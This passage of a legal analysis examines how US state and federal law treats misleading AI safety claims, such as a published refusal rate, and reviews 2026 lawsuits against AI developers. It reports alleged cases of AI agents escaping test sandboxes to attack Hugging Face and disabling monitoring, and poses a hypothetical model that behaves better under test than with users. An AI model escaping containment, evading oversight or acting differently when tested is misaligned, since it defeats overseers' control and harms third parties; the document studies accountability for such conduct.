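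Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them clear. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

If OpenAI told the public that it was following its framework, the exception protects that statement as long as the company's reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. OpenAI has a fair argument that it was, because it disclosed its reading when it released the model, before the complaint. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and good faith is no defence to it. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's honesty could affect only the size of the penalty.

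Ambiguity makes the answer to the second question hard to predict. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they also tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor when a law imposes penalties. OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

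The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly said whether it opened one. It sued OpenAI in November over a different episode. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims in that suit under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Will developers just say less?

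A developer can reduce its risk under these laws by publishing fewer checkable claims. "We take biological risks seriously" is much harder to prove false than a figure like "97%". A developer can also make its framework vaguer, and Stelling and colleagues found many frameworks vague even before SB 53 took effect.

The laws limit this tactic but do not prevent it. A large developer must publish the results of its assessments, but California requires only a summary, and a developer could probably comply by writing that the model stayed below its risk threshold. New York's new office could demand more. Some of the extra caution would also be an improvement, such as a note that nobody measured refusals in ordinary use.

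### Is $1 million enough?

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. In the earlier example, the rerun had an expected cost of $2.1 million, and skipping it carried a 10% chance of exposure. The maximum penalty would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of skipping. SB 53 removes the legal advantage of not knowing, but a company that considers only money would still skip the rerun.

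The total could be higher if courts treated each repetition of a false figure as a separate violation, a question the law does not settle. The penalty also adds to other liability, including investor suits that could use a developer's filings as evidence. Still, the objection is largely right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

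That was partly deliberate. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which according to Lawfare would have required outside audits and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it does not justify such a low penalty for false disclosure.

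### Free speech and federal law

Developers may also challenge these laws under the First Amendment. xAI has already sued over a different California law, which requires AI companies to reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the suit's description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The trade-secret objection applies less to SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish as long as they describe what they removed and why.

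The ban on false statements is easier to defend than a duty to disclose, since the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A developer's best reply would be that catastrophic risk is a matter of public debate, and that in *New York Times v. Sullivan* carelessness was not enough to make a newspaper liable for false statements about a public official. That argument has some force for a chief executive's essay on the dangers of AI, but much less for a refusal rate reported in a document that accompanies a product.

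Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Who would find the leak?

A ban on false statements does little if nobody can detect them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even serious events can fall outside the law's duty to report incidents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the state said this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

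SB 53 protects whistleblowers, though Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ana might qualify because she runs safety tests. Ben, who works on training data, probably would not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Whistleblowers help mainly in Version 1, because nobody in Version 2 knows that the published figure is false.

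Audits suit Version 2 better because an auditor can combine the separate pieces of information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. But to find the leak, an auditor would need only access to both the training data and the test requests, not the ability to detect lies. For Version 4, the auditor would also need a sample of users' conversations.

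California seems to be moving in this direction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed further bills related to independent audits by mid-September 2026.

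### Does the 97% concern catastrophic risk?

The American bans apply to the sentence "The model refuses 97% of harmful biology requests" only if it is about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or compliance with the framework. That depends on which requests were in the test. If they were for help making or spreading a deadly virus, the sentence is about managing catastrophic risk, because the refusal rate describes a safeguard against a biological weapon. The sentence is not about managing catastrophic risk if the requests were for help with minor harms, such as growing mould to annoy a neighbour, or for facts found in any textbook.

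If the model could not give expert-level help even when it did not refuse, its refusals would have little to do with catastrophic risk as California defines it. But a developer that presents the refusal rate as evidence of its protection against biological weapons could hardly argue later that the rate was unrelated to that risk. If the developer's framework sets a minimum refusal rate for release, the sentence reporting the rate may also be a claim that the developer complied with the framework.

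Suppose that the test was about weapons, that the model could give expert-level help, and that the company is a large frontier developer.

| Version | California and New York | EU, if the company sends the figure to the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Chloe knows everything | Violation, because she did not act in good faith | Fine for intentional supply of misleading information |
| 2: knowledge is split | Violation, unless a reasonable developer would also have missed the leak | Fine if missing the leak was negligent |
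| 3: a manager cancels the rerun | Violation, because publishing without the rerun was unreasonable | Fine for at least negligence |
| 4: the model behaves differently under test | No violation if the company made the checks that careful developers make | No fine on the same condition |

Version 3 is much simpler under these laws than under the doctrine of willful blindness. The state does not have to prove how likely the manager thought a leak was, or connect the manager to Chloe's sentence. The company had reason to suspect the test, could have rerun it, and published anyway.

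In Version 4, the exception should protect a company that compared its tests with ordinary use and found no difference. A company that never made the comparison would have to show that careful developers usually didn't make it either, which is becoming harder to do. If the company repeats the 97% figure after learning the real rate, it is making a new statement, and that statement would be neither honest nor reasonable.

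A company that did everything right could still violate the duty to follow its framework. Suppose the company promises in its framework to release only models that refuse at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. The model in Version 4 refuses 70% of those requests from ordinary users, so the company has broken its promise. If the framework instead requires a score of at least 95% on a named test, the company has complied. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can choose the second wording.

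## Consumer protection suits over AI safety claims

A company can violate US consumer protection law with a misleading statement that all its employees believed. Courts decide whether a statement is deceptive by considering how a reasonable customer would understand it, so they usually don't need to find an employee whose guilty state of mind counts as the company's. These laws also cover far more subjects than SB 53, which bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk. States and private groups used consumer protection laws in several suits against AI developers in 2026, but many of their claims are about dangerous conduct and would not require a false statement.

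### Deception without a deceiver

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC (2016), the agency that enforces it, treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it meets two conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably under the circumstances.
2. It is material to what they do or decide about a product.

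The FTC adopted this test in 1983. A claim can be deceptive even if it would mislead only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The agency also does not have to prove that anyone was actually injured, according to an outline of FTC law published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers.

An early privacy case shows how the FTC can use this test when an employee has made an honest mistake. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly emailed 669 people who had signed up for reminders to take their medicine, many of them users of the antidepressant Prozac, and accidentally made every address visible to every recipient. The FTC alleged that Lilly's promise of confidentiality was deceptive because the company had failed to train the employee properly or to have anyone experienced check the email program. It did not allege that anyone had meant to expose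 the addresses. Lilly settled in 2002, so no court ruled on the theory.

### A reasonable basis for the figure

The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on what experts in the field consider adequate, what better evidence would cost and how much harm a false claim could do. A company that describes its evidence, for example by writing "tests show", must have at least the evidence it describes.

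The FTC could therefore challenge the 97% figure in two ways. It could prove that the figure was misleading, and the company's good faith would be no defence. Or it could prove that the company had too little evidence for the figure, without proving the model's real refusal rate. The second approach resembles negligence because it compares the company's checks with those that competent testers would expect.

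### What the FTC can recover

The FTC can ask a federal court to order a company to stop a deceptive practice, but it has more difficulty obtaining money. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen over advertisements for "clean diesel" cars, and the resulting settlements returned more than $9.5 billion to buyers. The FTC sued under its power to seek court orders, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that this power does not extend to recovering money. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure, but in most deception cases it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Civil penalties usually require a violation of an earlier order or a specific rule. Fault therefore affects how much a company pays much more than it affects whether the company's statement was deceptive.

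Private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so its enforcement depends heavily on the agency's priorities. The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October 2026, Curi reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands also covered marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). This suggests that the agency is interested in what the companies told customers as well as in what their models did.

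### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. California courts consider a practice "fraudulent" if members of the public are likely to be deceived, even if it is not common-law fraud. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can use it to enforce many other laws. A practice can be "unfair" even if nobody made a false statement.

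| Who sues | Must that party have lost anything? | What the party can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC, under section 5 | No | An order to stop; refunds or penalties only in limited circumstances |
| California's attorney general and certain local prosecutors, under the UCL | No | An order to stop, restitution, and up to $2,500 for each violation |
| A private plaintiff, under the UCL | Yes, money or property | An order to stop, and restitution of money the defendant took |

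Because the maximum penalty of $2,500 applies to each violation, the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 California customers of an AI developer, the maximum would be $250 million. Judges have wide discretion over both the count and the amount, and they must consider whether the company acted willfully.

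### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had not known about the escape until Hugging Face detected the intrusion. They warned that the company might have violated consumer protection laws and told it to preserve its records.

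California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the UCL and the state's law on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or use of property. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave the public two main assurances about its tests:

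- It tested models in secure research environments, called sandboxes, that were strong enough to keep them from causing damage outside.
- It monitored the models robustly and kept its experimental tests under "constant oversight".

Bonta alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of these policies as the Preparedness Framework, which allegedly called for continuous monitoring that OpenAI never put in place. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

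OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published technical and independent reports. His reply answers the charge of dangerous conduct better than the charge of misleading the public. If other developers also struggle to control their agents, OpenAI's tests may have been no worse than theirs, but that would not make a promise of constant oversight accurate.

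### Does California need to prove that OpenAI knew?

Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Of those two verbs, only "ignored" implies that staff knew about the signs.

The misleading-statement claim should survive whether or not any employee meant to deceive. Under its Unfair Competition Law, California has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public. If the company promised constant oversight and nobody was watching, the promise was misleading, even if the person who wrote it believed a colleague was watching.

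Proof that OpenAI knew its safeguards were failing could still help California in other ways. A judge who finds that it knew is likely to set a higher penalty. Knowledge also matters to the nuisance claim. When a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, it required proof that they had known of the danger. Alleging knowledge may also make a judge less sympathetic to OpenAI, which is a good tactical reason to include the allegation.

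### Is "robust monitoring" a factual claim?

OpenAI could argue that "robust" is puffery, or vague praise, a defense that has defeated some investors' claims. The word has no agreed definition, and no one can measure the robustness of monitoring the way they can measure a refusal rate. "Constant oversight" is easier to test, because it is false if there was any time when no person or system was watching. The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will therefore matter a great deal, but the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases them.

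California's best reply is that even a vague promise can imply a minimum standard. A reasonable reader might not know how many alarms robust monitoring requires, but would probably expect it to detect hundreds of agents attacking another company. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it.

OpenAI could answer that even good monitoring sometimes fails. This argument would be stronger if failures were rare, but the figure of 80 incidents is weak evidence either way, because its meaning depends on who caught them. It would be evidence that the monitoring worked if OpenAI's own monitors caught 79 of them, and strong evidence for California if outsiders caught most of them. The figure is more damaging to the claim about secure sandboxes, at least if many of the incidents were escapes. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report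 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Florida's suit and the nonprofits' suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, mostly about harm to ChatGPT users, including children. Two are mainly about false statements.

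Count III relies on Florida's consumer protection law, which defines a deceptive act much as the FTC does. Among other things, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". Elsewhere, Florida challenges the same testing as an unfair practice and as negligence. If OpenAI had never mentioned its tests, the allegation about false statements would disappear, but the company could still be liable for testing too little.

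The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer protection law. A violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness is enough.

Count IX alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, based on OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default. Florida again alleges that the company knew or should have known the truth. But common-law fraud normally requires knowledge or something close to it, so showing only that OpenAI should have known may not be enough. The court may therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts as OpenAI's, a question it can largely avoid under Count III.

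OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in similar cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In September Florida also asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

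On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order but no money. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the groups object to, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. None of the five is a misleading statement. The groups rely on the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk being true, and write that the companies "are not wrong".

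| Suit | Claims about misleading statements | Claims about dangerous conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California v. OpenAI | Assurances about sandboxes and monitoring | Testing without adequate safeguards; public nuisance |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Assurances about ChatGPT's safety, reliability and testing | Unfair practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance and others |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | None among the five listed practices | Developing and deploying dangerous systems; public nuisance |

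Of the three suits, California's is the closest to a dispute over a misleading evaluation, because it concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. But those assurances are about how safely OpenAI ran the tests, not about the results.

### Is a system card an advertisement?

The FTC's authority over deception covers only commercial speech. The agency decides what is commercial using factors from a 1988 case about the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, which had paid newspapers and magazines to print its essay about a medical study of smoking and heart disease. The factors include whether the text refers to a specific product, whether it describes the product's qualities, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A system card describes a specific product's qualities, and a company usually publishes it when it starts selling that product. The comparison is imperfect because a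 developer publishes the card on its own website rather than paying others to print it.

California's leading case concerned statements even less like advertisements. Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories through press releases and letters to newspapers, universities and others. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that these statements could be commercial speech. The court considered whether the speaker was in business, whether the audience included likely customers or people who could influence them, and whether the statements were factual claims about the company's own operations or products. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without resolving the constitutional question, which remains open.

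The 97% refusal rate easily meets the Nike test. Statements about how a developer monitors its experiments probably meet it too, since Nike's statements were also about how it made its products. An executive's essay on whether AI could destroy humanity is much harder to treat as commercial speech.

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish much of the content of their system cards. A developer might therefore argue that its card is a legal disclosure and not marketing, but this argument is weak because customers also rely on food labels and safety instructions, which businesses have to publish. In the pelvic mesh case, the misleading communications included the instructions packed with the implants.

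### Are its readers consumers?

Most people who pay for a chatbot never open its system card. Experts, regulators and business customers read it more often. The FTC can protect business customers as well as individuals, and it judges a statement aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view. California's attorney general doesn't have to show that any particular person read the card.

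An expert audience could help or hurt a developer, depending on the error. Experts know that a model may behave differently outside a test, so they might not read a test score as a promise about ordinary users. But their expertise would not tell them that most of the test requests had leaked.

Materiality is a further difficulty, because someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care how often it refuses to help make a biological weapon. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption. The agency would have a stronger case if it focused on business customers, who could be blamed for what the model tells the public.

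### What a private plaintiff can get

Until California voters changed the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in 2004, anyone could sue under it on the public's behalf, as the activist who sued Nike did. Private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and if that practice was a misleading statement, they must have relied on it.

California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can also satisfy the requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a threat to its mission, provided it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit. The Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits suing the five developers claim to have done this. This may let them sue, but they paid the developers nothing that a court could order returned, which helps explain why they ask only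 for an injunction.

A customer who paid for a model because of the 97% figure could seek restitution, perhaps the difference between the price and what the model was worth. The UCL does not provide damages, so a customer hurt by someone the model helped would need a different claim to recover for the injury. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, combines a UCL claim with claims for negligence and defective design, which can lead to damages.

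Private plaintiffs in California also have to prove that a company's claim was false or misleading. Showing that the company lacked evidence for it is not enough, although public prosecutors can demand that the company produce its evidence. This matters for AI evaluations because outsiders can rarely establish a model's real refusal rate without the developer's data. Business customers face a further obstacle because some California courts have refused to apply the UCL to contracts between sophisticated companies.

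### Versions 2 and 4

A public enforcer would have a straightforward case in Version 2, where knowledge is split. The 97% figure is misleading, so it is deceptive if it is commercial speech and matters to customers. California's attorney general would not have to combine what Ana, Ben and Chloe knew, or show that any of them was careless. The employees' honesty would probably reduce the penalty. Florida could also seek its penalty for willful violations, because a company that could have found the leak in a few minutes probably should have known that the figure was misleading.

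In Version 4, where the model behaves better under test than with ordinary users, the result depends more on the card's wording. An unqualified statement that the model refuses 97% of harmful requests would be false for ordinary users, and the company could be liable for it even if it made every check a careful developer would make. Consumer protection law is stricter in that case than SB 53, which has an exception for honest and reasonable statements. But those checks should have given the company a reasonable basis for the figure, so an enforcer would have to prove that the figure was wrong, probably by using the developer's own records of users' conversations. A court might then only order the company to correct the card. Florida's penalty would probably not apply, because the company had no reason to know that the model behaved differently with ordinary users.

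If the card states only that the model refused 97% of requests "in our test", the claim is literally true. An enforcer would have to show that reasonable readers would still take it as a prediction about ordinary use. Readers are likely to take it that way if the developer put the figure on a sales page for business customers, and less likely to if it appeared in a technical document with a clear warning that nobody had measured refusals outside the test.
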